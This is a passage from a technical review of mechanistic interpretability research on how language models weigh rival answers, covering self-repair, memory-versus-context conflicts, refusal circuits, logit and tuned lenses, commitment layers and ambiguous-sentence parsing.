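Self-repair makes it harder to tell why one candidate beat another. Suppose candidate A has a logit of 5 and candidate B a logit of 4, and one head contributes 2.0 to A. Without self-repair, ablating the head would reduce A to 3, and B would win. If later components restore 1.2, A falls only to 4.2 and still wins. A researcher who looked only at the model's final answer would conclude that the head didn't affect which candidate won, although its contribution was twice A's original lead over B.

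The same mistake is possible with heads that suppress a candidate. L11H10 suppresses a word less when L10H7 has already lowered it, and McDougall and colleagues found that ablating L10H7 often makes L11H10 suppress more. So even if the word stays down after L10H7 is ablated, L10H7 may have kept it down in the original run.

Ablation can also make a head appear to suppress a word that it helps. In Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda set the output of a last-layer head to zero on tokens where the head was helping the right word, and on some of them the word's logit rose. No attention head or MLP could respond to the change, so the rise came entirely from normalization. Rushing and Nanda recommend avoiding zero ablation or keeping the normalization divisor fixed. Researchers can also hold later components at their original outputs and compare the result with an ordinary ablation, which separates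 the head's own effect from the later components' response.

Backups are harder to find because a backup that does nothing in the intact model looks just like an irrelevant component. Gong and colleagues ablate each head twice, once with the main components in place and once without them, and rank heads by how much their effect grows when those components are missing. In GPT-2 Small, a randomly chosen backup outranked a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with about 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The method worked less well as a general predictor of repair. Its scores agreed with the measured repair in eleven of twelve tests covering several mechanisms, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

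The greatest risk is concluding that a losing candidate has no influence left. If ablating the head that carries B changes nothing, other heads may have supplied B again. Researchers can avoid this problem by altering the candidate itself, at a point where all the possible backups would read it. For example, if a researcher replaced "Mary" with "Anna" at the name's own position, before any later position had copied it, the name movers and the backups would all have only "Anna" to copy.

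## Rival answers from memory, from the context and from a default refusal

The name movers in GPT-2 Small and their backups all copy the same name. On other prompts, different parts of a model support different answers. For example, if a prompt states that Google developed the iPhone and then asks who developed it, a language model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from its training. A chatbot can also decline to answer.

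### Scaling the head that recalls

In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) studied the conflict between memory and context in Pythia and GPT-2 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. They wrote 62,992 prompts, pairing every country with every other country's capital. Each prompt stated a false capital, such as London for Poland, and then asked for the country's capital. The models gave the real capital more often when the country was common in the training data, and larger models relied on memory more. The models were also less likely to repeat a false capital that was common in the training data, such as Beijing, than a rare one, such as Palikir, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the more familiar candidate won. Perhaps the models associate Beijing so strongly with China that it makes a poor answer for Poland.

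Yu and colleagues then calculated how much each of the 384 heads in Pythia-1.4B favoured one capital over the other. A head in layer 15 consistently favoured the memorized capital, and one in layer 19 favoured the capital in the prompt. When the researchers multiplied the memory head's value vectors by −0.7, the share of answers taken from the prompt rose from 26% to 86%, and the share taken from memory fell from 43% to 4%. The negative multiplier reverses the head's effect instead of just switching the head off.

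Pushing the model towards memory was harder. Strengthening the memory head raised the share of memorized answers only from 43% to 50%. The head mainly promotes geographical words, and on other kinds of facts, such as which company makes a product, strengthening it made both answers less common. The head therefore seems to carry knowledge about places, and there is no evidence that it would determine the model's answer to the iPhone question.

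### Raising "Apple" or lowering "Google"

The iPhone example comes from *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024), which used 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small gave the false answer a higher probability than the true one in 96% of cases. In the early layers, the logit lens showed "Apple" most strongly at the position of "iPhone" and "Google" at its own position. Attention later carried both to the last position, and "Google" began to pull ahead after the fifth layer.

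Several heads in layers 7 to 10 copy "Google". L10H7 and L11H10, the same negative heads that lower "Mary" in the sentences about Mary and John, do the most to counteract this. Together they account for about 70% of the direct effect in favour of the true answer, "Apple". Both attend to "Google" and subtract a little over 1 from its logit. They don't retrieve "Apple", and they give it less support than is average for their layers.

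To test how much these heads matter, Ortu and colleagues multiplied the heads' attention to "Google" by five. The true answer then won in 50% of cases instead of 4%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B raised the true answer's share from 30% to 50%.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, repeated the experiment and found two flaws in the prompts. Without the false statement, GPT-2 Small put the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts, so memory had not supplied a leading candidate in almost half of them. More than half of the prompts were about cars or electronics, where names like "Microsoft Office 2007" contain the answer, which casts doubt on the finding that the model stores the fact at the subject's position. They still found the effect of the two heads after removing the unsuitable prompts, with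 the true answer's share rising from 5% to 46%. But the false answer still won more often in most topics other than cars, computers and telecoms.

Rewording the prompt had about as much effect as changing the heads. When a question such as "What company developed iPhone?" followed the false statement, GPT-2 Small gave the true answer in 49.8% of cases. Dotsinski and colleagues then strengthened the two heads on these questions as well. False answers fell from 2,171 to 175, but true answers rose only from 2,158 to 2,751. In the remaining 1,400 or so cases, the model produced some third word. Suppressing "Google" therefore helps whichever word ranks next, which may not be "Apple", as one would expect if the heads act on a single candidate and not on the relation between two.

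### Conflicts in larger models

The same method is much less effective on Llama 3.1 8B. Dotsinski and colleagues found one head that strongly favoured the false answer, but switching it off raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%. Strengthening the two heads that most favoured the true answer had a similarly small effect. Either the larger model distributes this computation across more heads, or the logit lens does not reveal the heads that matter.

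A head's role can also change with the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, removed heads from Gemma-2B in two kinds of conflict, one where a single sentence states a false capital and one where a fluent paragraph argues for it. Of the four heads whose removal most increased the false capital's probability in the single-sentence prompts, two had the opposite effect when removed in the paragraph prompts. Removing head 3 in layer 9, for instance, raised the probability by 0.13 in the single-sentence prompts and lowered it by 0.17 in the paragraph prompts. Calling such a component a "memory head" is misleading, since its effect depends on the output of earlier layers.

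Li and colleagues also removed several heads at once, choosing ones whose individual removal made the true capital more likely. The capital's average probability was 0.03 in the intact model, 0.12 after removing the head with the largest effect and 0.24 after removing the top three, but only 0.14 after removing the top ten. If each head's contribution were fixed, removing ten of these heads should normally help more than removing three. The result doesn't quite prove that the heads interact, because the extra removals might have raised some third word even more. Even if they do interact, this could be ordinary self-repair and not necessarily interaction between candidates.

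The researchers' remedy gives some further support to the idea of changing votes. They run the model once and record the chosen heads' outputs, then run it again and add scaled copies of those outputs. This mostly worked better than scaling the heads during a single run, where changing an early head can alter what a later one does.

In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) repeated the experiment on capitals with 31 models of up to 32 billion parameters and added five other kinds of fact. Larger models again tended to rely more on memory, although model families differed a great deal. The effect of a country's frequency was clear in only 17 of the models and vanished in Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B. One explanation they offer is that models trained on far more text store even rare facts firmly, so frequency no longer predicts how strong a memory is.

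When nothing in the prompt contradicted the right answer, GPT-2 and the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters still never named the right author of a book. So when they repeated a false author from the prompt, no correct answer from memory was competing with it. For capitals, models above about a billion parameters gave at least 85% of the answers correctly, so false capitals in the prompt did compete with correct ones from memory.

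The wording of the prompt had a large effect on which answer the models gave. For Qwen3-14B, replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of Poland is" changed the share of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. In Pythia-2.8B, an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells, placed between the false statement and the question, raised the share of answers taken from the prompt from 29% to 93%. In other model families, the same paragraph often had the opposite effect. Neither change gives the model new evidence about capitals, so the outcome can't depend only on how well the model knows the memorized answer and how clearly the prompt states the false one.

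*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) found that the strength of a model's memory had almost no effect on whether the model followed the context. Four of its five models followed the context in 97% to 100% of cases when they were unsure of the fact and in 94% to 99% when they were sure. With rates this close to 100%, the context's influence may have been too large for a stronger memory to overcome. *Task Matters* (2025) found that a contradictory passage lowered performance even on questions that called only for the model's own knowledge, and that more plausible passages lowered it more.

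### A switch that comes before the answers

A user can also tell the model which source to use. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on prompts that contained a false statement, a question, and an instruction either to ignore the statement or to rely on it alone. They then copied attention outputs at the last position from one run into another that differed only in the instruction. Copying the outputs of layers 12 to 16 was enough to switch the answer. But the context's answer stayed improbable until after layer 24, so those earlier layers seem to carry the choice of source rather than the answer itself.

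Minder and colleagues found a single direction in layer 16 that controls whether the model answers from the context or from memory. They deleted the instruction saying which to use and set the residual stream's value along that direction to 6 for the context or −6 for memory. The fine-tuned model then answered correctly in both modes for 83% of the examples, compared with 95% when it had the written instruction. Using the same direction in the ordinary chat version of the model, which had not been trained on the task, gave 73%. They also found similar directions in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

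In the iPhone example, a high value at layer 16 would lead layer 24 to write "Google", and a low value would lead it to write "Apple". The model usually doesn't write the losing answer at the last position at all, so it isn't adding up votes for each answer. When the prompt contains an instruction, the instruction sets the layer 16 value before either answer is prominent at that position, so the value doesn't come from a contest between the two answers. It is less clear what sets the value in a prompt without instructions. It could be the relative strength of the two candidates, but it could equally be the wording, which would help explain why small changes of phrasing matter so much.

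### Refusal as the default

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025) describes a circuit that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question. The researchers built a substitute for the model that replaces the MLP neurons with "features", units that often correspond to recognizable concepts. They traced how features affect one another in the substitute and tested the results by changing the same features in the real model.

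They compared questions about which sport two people play, the basketball player Michael Jordan and an unknown "Michael Batkin". The circuit works roughly as follows:

1. The format of a chat with a user activates a group of "can't answer" features, whatever the question is. These features promote the "I" that begins "I apologize".
2. A name activates "unknown name" features, also by default, and they strengthen the "can't answer" features.
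3. If the name is familiar, features specific to that person activate more general "known entity" and "known answer" features.
4. Those general features inhibit both the "unknown name" and the "can't answer" features, and the model gives an answer.

With "Michael Batkin", nothing triggers the inhibition. Sports features still promote the name of a sport, but an apology has more support.

Artificially activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin question made the model invent a sport, in one case chess. Weakening them on the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words like "Underspecified". The model seems to make a similar error without any intervention. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, it named a famous one that he didn't write. The "known answer" features were weakly active, presumably because the name was familiar, and strongly inhibiting them led the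 model to refuse.

Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to cause a refusal, and most interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity to have an effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

Here one representation does weaken another before the output, which the studies of "Google" and "Apple" don't clearly show. But the familiarity of the name, not the rival answer, inhibits the refusal, so the refusal can be suppressed even when "Basketball" is weak. In the Karpathy case, the model had no correct title available, and familiarity still suppressed the refusal. By the same logic, the word "iPhone" should be enough to suppress the refusal whether the model then answers "Google" or "Apple".

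### Refusal as a late correction

Other models seem to work the other way round. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on questions that they could answer and questions that they couldn't. For each question, they took the highest logit among words that begin a refusal and subtracted it from the highest logit among all other words. They then divided this margin into the contributions of individual heads and MLPs:

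$$\Delta = \kappa + \sum_k v_k$$

Here $v_k$ is the contribution of component $k$, and $\kappa$ is the contribution of the biases and the original embedding. A positive margin means the model is about to answer. Positive contributions built up through the early and middle layers, and negative contributions came mostly in the last fifth of the network. On 27% of the unanswerable questions, the negative contributions were too small to offset the positive ones, so the margin stayed positive.

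Multiplying the output of the refusal components by up to three reduced unjustified answers from 30% to 20% of unanswerable questions but raised needless refusals from 32% to 42% of answerable ones. Even when their output was multiplied by a thousand, which after normalization makes nearly everything else in the residual stream negligible, the model still gave many unjustified answers. Scaling up the answering components in the same way almost eliminated needless refusals.

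When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components they classed as supporting answers, the models switched from refusing to answering much more often than the reverse (31.7% against 3.4%). A plain sum of the components' contributions can explain this without a more complicated interaction. They classed a component as supporting answers if it contributed more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones. Such a component may well oppose an answer when the question is unanswerable, so removing it would make an answer more likely.

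The individual contributions largely contained the information that the models needed. A small network trained on them was 12.2 percentage points more accurate than the models' own margin at judging whether to answer. A logistic regression, which only reweights the contributions and adds them up, gained 10.6 points. Much of the models' error therefore seems to come from giving the contributions the wrong weights.

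A representation that distinguishes unknown names can even make refusal less likely. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a direction in layer 25 that separated invented names from real ones without error but lowered the logits of words that begin a refusal. For the prompt "Capital of Norlandia?", the logit lens at that layer gave a probability of about 99% to "Nor", which repeats the start of the name.

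The contrast with Claude 3.5 Haiku may come from differences in training, and may also come partly from the methods. Nguyen and colleagues measured what each component adds to the final margin, and that measure can't show whether a sign of familiarity has already weakened a refusal in an earlier layer.

### When a vote depends on its rival

*Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes recall as the sum of contributions from different attention heads. Some heads attend to the subject of a sentence and raise the scores of many words associated with it. Others attend to the relation, such as "plays the sport of", and raise the scores of many words of the right kind. Some do both. For "iPhone was developed by", subject heads might add 2 each to the scores of "Apple" and "touchscreen", while relation heads add 2 each to "Apple" and "Google". "Apple" then has the highest total, 4, because both kinds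 of head raised its score, and no head has to compare the candidates.

Every logit in a transformer is a sum by construction, so showing that contributions add up doesn't rule out competition between candidates. In a competition, the size of one candidate's contribution would depend on the strength of the other. Suppose the context gives "Google" a logit of 6 and memory gives "Apple" a logit of 4, so that softmax over the two gives "Google" a probability of 88%. If a stronger memory raises "Apple" to 7 and the contributions are independent, "Google" stays at 6 and its probability falls to 27%. If the candidates inhibit each other, "Google" might drop to 5, and its probability to 12%. The model answers "Apple" in both cases, so counting answers, as most studies of these conflicts do, can't distinguish inhibition from independent contributions.

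The same problem affects another result from Ortu and colleagues. The true answer won more often when it resembled the false one, reaching almost 45% in Pythia-6.9B for the most similar pairs. Competition could explain this if similar candidates are harder for a model to separate. But if their vectors in the unembedding matrix are also similar, a contribution that raises the logit for "Google" also tends to raise the logit for "Apple", and simply adding the contributions would shrink the gap between them.

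A direct test of suppression would keep the false statement fixed, strengthen "Apple" at the position of "iPhone" in an early layer, and measure how strongly the middle layers represent "Google". It would then strengthen "Google" and measure "Apple". None of the experiments on "Google" and "Apple" did this. Researchers would also need the usual control with a random vector, and they would have to check whether any suppression affects more than the next word, for instance by asking the model which company the prompt mentioned. If the model could still name Google just as reliably, "Apple" would have determined the next word without making "Google" unavailable for other uses.

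## Late commitment as seen through the logit lens

The finding that "Google" pulls ahead of "Apple" after the fifth layer of GPT-2 Small came from the logit lens, which decodes a middle layer's output as if it came from the last layer. In many models and tasks, the eventual answer takes the lead only in later layers. This isn't necessarily a sign of competition, since an answer can take the lead late without a competing candidate, and the timing depends heavily on which lens is used.

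### Reading a middle layer

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*. A model's final logits depend on the residual stream $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ and on the output $f_k$ that each later layer adds to it:

$$L = \text{Norm}\Big(h_\ell + \sum_{k>\ell} f_k\Big)\,W_U$$

Here Norm is the final normalization and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. The logit lens leaves out the sum:

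$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{Norm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

After softmax, this gives the predictions the model would make if all the later layers added nothing.

nostalgebraist found that logit-lens readings in the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, tend to go from nonsense to words of roughly the right kind and then to the final prediction. After "an aut", the leading continuation was first "oreceptor" and later "oregressive". After "model with 175", the leading continuation was first "million" and later a comma, although the actual text continued with "billion".

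The logit lens works only because neighbouring layers tend to use similar directions to represent similar things. As nostalgebraist points out, a model could rotate its vectors at every layer and still compute the same function, but the lens would then return gibberish.

### What the tuned lens corrects

Real models don't go that far, but their directions do drift with depth. Later layers also add something on average, so replacing their contribution with zero isn't neutral. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, correct for both problems:

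$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The matrix $A_\ell$ maps the layer's directions to those of the last layer, and the vector $b_\ell$ approximates what the later layers typically add. The researchers leave the model unchanged and train $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final ones as closely as possible.

For some models, the correction is large. In BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top word was often the input token in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens systematically favoured some words over others, and its average word probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B differ by only 0.0068 bits. A bias that large can make a word's probability seem to fall in late layers only because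 the lens overestimated it in early ones.

Training the lens on the final output creates a different risk, since the lens may learn to turn early signs of an answer into the answer. To check whether the lens relies on the same information as the model, Belrose and colleagues found the directions that most affected the lens and erased them from the model's activations. In layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the directions that had more effect on the lens also tended to have more effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This is good evidence that the two use similar information, but it doesn't show that the model has already formed an answer at that layer.

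### Where commitment begins

The commitment layer is the earliest layer from which the leading candidate stays the same to the end:

$$c = \min\{\ell : \hat{w}_k = \hat{w}_L \text{ for all } k \ge \ell\}$$

Here $\hat{w}_k$ is the top word after layer $k$, and $L$ is the last layer. If a word leads at layer 10, falls behind at 15 and leads again from 20 on, the commitment layer is 20. Belrose and colleagues call this quantity prediction depth and use it to measure how hard an example is.

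*Lexical Reference Frames* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the choice of lens makes a big difference. OLMo3-7B, a 32-layer model, ranks "Guardian" (29%) above "Times" (22%) as the next word after "A review of Boulter's performance in The". The table compares the top word under the logit lens, the J-lens and the paper's own method, LexFrame.

| After layer | Logit lens | J-lens | LexFrame |
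|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | oretical | flavours | Bill |
| 8 | nto | urga | Bill |
| 12 | comparison | line breaks | Times |
| 16 | orem | Illustrated | Guardian |
| 20 | odor | Guardian | Guardian |
| 24 | Guardian | Guardian | Guardian |

Among the layers shown, commitment begins at layer 24, 20 or 16, depending on the method. "Times", the eventual runner-up, appears only in the LexFrame column, so someone using either of the other lenses wouldn't know that it had ever led.

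LexFrame sends the state at the current position through the model's remaining layers. The current position can still attend to earlier ones, but a typical attention output replaces any further attention among those earlier positions. Across 8,128 positions in ordinary text, LexFrame's top word matched the final prediction throughout the last 81% of OLMo3's layers on average. The figure was 9% for the J-lens and 11% for the logit lens. The same model therefore commits after about a fifth of its layers according to LexFrame, but after about nine-tenths according to the other two lenses.

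LexFrame's reading includes much of the computation that the model has yet to do, so its earlier answer isn't simply the better one. A version that included all the remaining computation would reproduce the model's output at every layer, which would put the commitment layer at zero for every prompt. An early LexFrame reading means that the remaining layers can reach the answer from the current state with little further exchange among earlier positions. A late logit-lens reading means that the answer doesn't appear in the format the output uses until a late layer, and neither reading identifies a point at which the answer was selected.

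*Hidden Commitment* (2026), which studies models that silently pick one of two answers, also found that the onset of commitment varied with the measure used. Comparing the two answers' first tokens with a logit lens gave a median onset of layer 4.5 across 30 items. Measures based on changes in internal activity that the researchers had linked to commitment gave medians of layer 11 and layer 15.

The depth also varies with the word. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) applied the tuned lens to four models with up to 8 billion parameters. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3-8B, which both have 32 layers, words such as "the" first became the top prediction around layer 5 on average, while nouns, verbs and adjectives did so closer to layer 20.

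### Stopping early

Once a model's prediction is settled, skipping the remaining layers could save time. Early-exit systems usually stop at the first layer where the top word's probability exceeds a threshold. When Gu and colleagues set the threshold so that early predictions matched the full model's 95% of the time, logit lens and J-lens readings allowed a system to skip at most 4% of the layers. LexFrame would have allowed it to skip 42% to 45%, but it saves no time in practice because its readings require running those layers.

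*SimLens for Early Exit in Large Language Models* (2025) uses less compute for this idea by running a middle state through the later layers with only the start token and the last token of the prompt. At each method's best layer, SimLens's accuracy was within about one percentage point of the logit lens's, so the choice of lens matters much less when a researcher can pick the best layer for each.

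*One Size Does Not Fit All* (2026) describes another problem with skipping layers. Later positions normally attend to the current position's states at every layer, so the system needs a substitute for the states it never computed. The layers after commitment may help the model predict later words even when they no longer change its prediction of the current one.

### Early answers that later layers overturn

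In Gupta and colleagues' tuned-lens readings of the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top tokens were among the ten most common, compared with 33% of the final predictions. Later layers overturned about 80% of these early guesses. To check whether the tuned lens simply favoured common tokens, the researchers trained another version that updated on the most common token a thousand times less often, but that token still dominated the early readings.

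A word like "the" probably leads at this stage because it is a good guess when the model has gathered little context. When a noun replaces it, we need not assume that the noun competed with a serious alternative.

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave models up to 40 worked examples of a classification task, such as judging whether a sentence is positive or negative, followed by a new item to classify. In one condition, they consistently swapped the labels in the examples. Accuracy with correct and swapped labels was similar in the early layers and then diverged sharply, between layers 13 and 14 in GPT-J for nearly all of the 14 data sets. After that, accuracy rose with correct labels and fell with swapped ones.

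With wrong examples, the full GPT-J model had an average accuracy of 37.4%. Removing everything after layer 16 raised it to 47.7%. Removing only the late attention heads worked almost as well (47.6%), while removing only the late MLPs barely helped (38.0%). But in GPT-NeoX-20B, removing the late layers raised accuracy by less than one point, and removing only the late heads did not raise it.

Halawi and colleagues traced part of the effect in GPT-J to five heads that attend to the labels of similar earlier examples and copy them. Removing these heads closed 39% of the accuracy gap between prompts with correctly and incorrectly labeled examples, and reduced accuracy only slightly when the labels were correct. On the toy task used to find them, the heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the correct label's. Belrose and colleagues found the same late decline with the tuned lens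 in BLOOM and GPT-Neo, where the logit lens doesn't work well.

These results don't establish that the model knows the right answer before a false one overrides it. The correct label need not have been the most probable word in the middle layers, because the accuracy measure corrects for a model's general preference for some labels. In a two-label task, it counts an answer as right if the correct label's probability is above its own median for the data set. The five heads clearly support the false label, but the score of 6.5 is a difference between two labels, so it doesn't show that the heads suppress the right one. Late copying added to a weak earlier preference would be enough to explain the results.

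*Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting* (2025) applies the finding by using a confidence threshold to stop a model before misleading context can affect its answer.

### English words before a Chinese answer

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (*Do Llamas Work in English?*, 2024) gave Llama-2 models four French words with their Chinese translations, then a fifth French word, such as "fleur", to translate. In the middle layers, the logit lens ranked the English word "flower" first. The Chinese word 花 overtook it only near the end of the network. The pattern was similar for translations from German and Russian, and for a task in which the model filled a gap in a Chinese sentence.

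In the 80-layer version, the logit lens gave nearly equal probability to every token in the vocabulary for the first 40 layers. English words dominated from layer 41 to 70, and Chinese words from layer 71 on. The team avoided the tuned lens because it is trained to match each layer to the final output, so it could have translated the English-like states into Chinese and hidden the effect.

Wendler and colleagues propose that the residual stream in the middle layers represents the concept of a flower, and that this concept lies closer to the English word because almost 90% of Llama-2's training text was in English. They prefer this explanation to the one the result seems to suggest, which is that the model translates into English first and then has to replace "flower" with 花. They measured how much of the residual stream lay along the directions of output words, relative to what they would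 expect for a word's own vector. The figure stayed at about 20% until roughly layer 70 and then rose to 30%, so most of what the middle layers represent has little to do with any immediate output word.

On that account, the same concept supports both "flower" and 花, and the last layers express it in the requested language, so "flower" isn't a rival answer even though it leads for 30 layers. Some component may still suppress "flower" at the end, but the experiment didn't test for this.

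### Suppression neurons and the last stage

Some researchers have tried to divide the whole forward pass into stages. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. The models kept 72% to 95% of their prediction accuracy, although changes to the first layer were catastrophic. From these and other tests, which also covered Microsoft's Phi models, they proposed four stages:

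- Detokenization: early layers join pieces of words and names into larger units.
- Feature engineering: the model builds up information about the text, with little progress towards the next word.
- Prediction ensembling: from about halfway, many components add support for plausible next words.
- Residual sharpening: the last layers remove features and candidates that would get in the way of the prediction.

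The evidence for the last stage comes largely from suppression neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues find them by using each neuron's weights to calculate its direct effect on the logit of every word in the vocabulary. Some neurons barely affect most words but strongly affect a small, related group. Prediction neurons raise that group's logits, and suppression neurons lower them. A clear example of a suppression neuron would be one that subtracts 2 from the logits of a few dozen related words and leaves the rest almost unchanged.

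Lad and colleagues found that prediction neurons become common around the middle of a model and peak at about 85% of its depth. Suppression neurons outnumber them in the final layers. In some Pythia models, the probabilities became more evenly spread in the last layers, so "sharpening" isn't always an accurate name for the result. This flattening suggests that suppression can lower the probability of an overconfident top prediction as well as remove weak alternatives.

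The stages are averages over many tokens, and Lad and colleagues caution that they overlap. The count of suppression neurons comes from the weights, which show which words a neuron can make less likely but not whether any of those words was a serious candidate. Each neuron suppresses a fixed set of words, so even widespread suppression of this kind wouldn't by itself be competition between candidates.

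### Absent, unreadable or unused

The 2020 post already warned that a word can appear late in the logit lens even when the model had it available earlier. In a text that repeats the phrase "when people say plasma", GPT-2 correctly predicts the second "plasma", but the word becomes the top prediction only in the very last layers. The word is available all along at its earlier position, where the logit lens continues to rank it unusually high. The late step is retrieving it from there to the position where the model must predict it.

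A candidate can also be present at the right position in a form that the lens misses. In OLMo3-7B after layer 16, Gu and colleagues compared the logit lens's direction for a word with the direction that would raise that word's final logit fastest. The two were 75 degrees apart on average, where 90 would mean unrelated. The second direction also changes with context, so no lens with one fixed direction per word can match it closely.

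Conversely, a word may be readable through the logit lens without having much effect. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls the logit lens correlational for this reason. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) gives an example from rhyming couplets. Suitable rhyme words appeared in the middle layers of both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, but only Gemma reliably used them. When the researchers skipped Gemma's layers 22 to 25, none of ten couplets rhymed. They take this as evidence that those layers are needed for commitment, but a model may need its last layers to produce any sensible word.

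The best evidence that the lenses are reliable comes from experiments that don't use them. Gupta and colleagues found with the tuned lens that, in multiple-choice questions, the letters A to D reach the top ranks in the first half of the model, after which the leading letter keeps changing. To test this, they took the state at the answer position while Pythia-6.9B was judging whether a text was positive or negative, and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they did this at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it at a later one. The change came at about the layer where the tuned lens showed the valid options reaching the top.

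The lens therefore tracked something that affects the output. But the experiment shows when the model fixes the set of possible answers, not when it selects one of them. A closer test of commitment would transplant states between two multiple-choice questions, one with answer B and the other with answer C, and look for the layer from which the model gives the transplanted answer.

*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) comes closer to testing a particular answer by removing the answer word's direction from the residual stream at four depths. In a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model, this changed whether the answer was right in 55% of cases on one reasoning task, with the largest effect in late layers. In smaller models, the effects reached 23% and 38% on the most affected tasks. The researchers don't claim that answers always form late. Self-repair could also contribute to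 the late peak, because fewer layers remain to restore the answer after a late removal.

### A lead without a loser

Even if a lens tracked the model's candidates perfectly, the commitment layer wouldn't show how the winner got ahead. Suppose that at layer 12, "Times" has a logit of 4 and "Guardian" a logit of 2. By layer 16, "Guardian" could have risen to 6 while "Times" stayed at 4, which would involve no suppression, or "Guardian" could have risen to 4 while "Times" fell to 2. In both cases, "Guardian" goes from 12% to 88% under a softmax over the two words.

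Looking at the logits themselves helps only a little. The logit for "Times" might fall just because the residual stream has grown and normalization has shrunk every logit, or because a component lowered it regardless of "Guardian".

Independent build-up and a contest both predict that commitment comes later when "Times" is stronger. If "Guardian" starts at a logit of 2 and gains one per layer without any interference, it overtakes a "Times" fixed at 4 after three layers and one fixed at 5 after four. To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would have to measure whether "Guardian" itself grows more slowly when "Times" is stronger, as with "Google" and "Apple".

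Gradual build-up also fits some broader evidence about depth. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) cites 2025 work which found that deeper models don't use their additional layers for more complex computation. If late layers mostly make small adjustments, the top candidate could change whenever two candidates are close, without any specific mechanism choosing between them.

Very late commitment would in any case be an odd way for a word to gain global access. By the logit lens, the final word in OLMo3-7B leads for only the last three or four of 32 layers on average, which leaves few later processes at that position to use it. LexFrame's figure is much earlier and would leave many. But in the newspaper example, "Guardian" had led for half of the model's layers by LexFrame's measure, and "Times" still finished with a probability of 22%.

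## Whether models hold rival readings of an ambiguous sentence in parallel

Rival candidates can be single next words, such as "Times" and "Guardian", or readings of an ambiguous sentence, each of which makes a whole range of next words more likely. In "She walked to the bank", "bank" could mean a financial institution or the side of a river. In "After the politician signed the bill", the ambiguity is grammatical. Most people take "the bill" as the object of "signed" and expect a new clause to follow. If the next word is "was", that reading fails because "the bill" has to be the subject of the new clause. Linguists call this a garden-path sentence because its opening leads readers to the wrong parse (grammatical structure).

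A model maintains two readings in parallel if it represents both at once, could change either without changing the other, and uses both in what it computes next. Three other situations can look the same:

- Blend: the model has a single state somewhere between the two senses of "bank", and moving it towards the river sense necessarily moves it away from the financial one.
- No decision yet: the model represents "bank" as a noun and a place, but nothing specific to rivers or money.
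- Reconstruction: the model has settled on the financial sense, but the word "bank" is still in the text, so it can work out the other sense if "mud" appears later.

Whether a residual stream state can hold both senses of an ambiguous sentence depends on the directions that represent them. If the directions are orthogonal, a state with a component of 3 along one and 2 along the other contains both senses, and later layers can read each separately. If the directions are opposite, the two components leave a net 1 toward the first sense, which is indistinguishable from weak support for that sense alone.

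Next-word probabilities can't settle the matter. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give the formula for a parser that keeps several readings $r$ and averages their predictions:

$$P(w) = \sum_r P(w \mid r)\,P(r)$$

Suppose the object reading of "the bill" has a probability of 90% and the subject reading 10%, and that "was" has a probability of 0% under the object reading and 30% under the subject reading. The overall probability of "was" is then 3%. But a network that represented neither reading could also learn from its training text that "was" follows such openings 3% of the time.

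### Ambiguity in human readers and listeners

Psycholinguists have argued for decades about whether people parse serially, keeping one structure and going back if it fails, or in parallel. One objection to parallel parsing is that running several parsers at once takes more resources. *Real-Time Parallel Processing of Grammatical Structure in the Fronto-Striatal System* counters this objection with a simulated recurrent network that kept several parses, some more strongly preferred than others, without needing extra resources for each.

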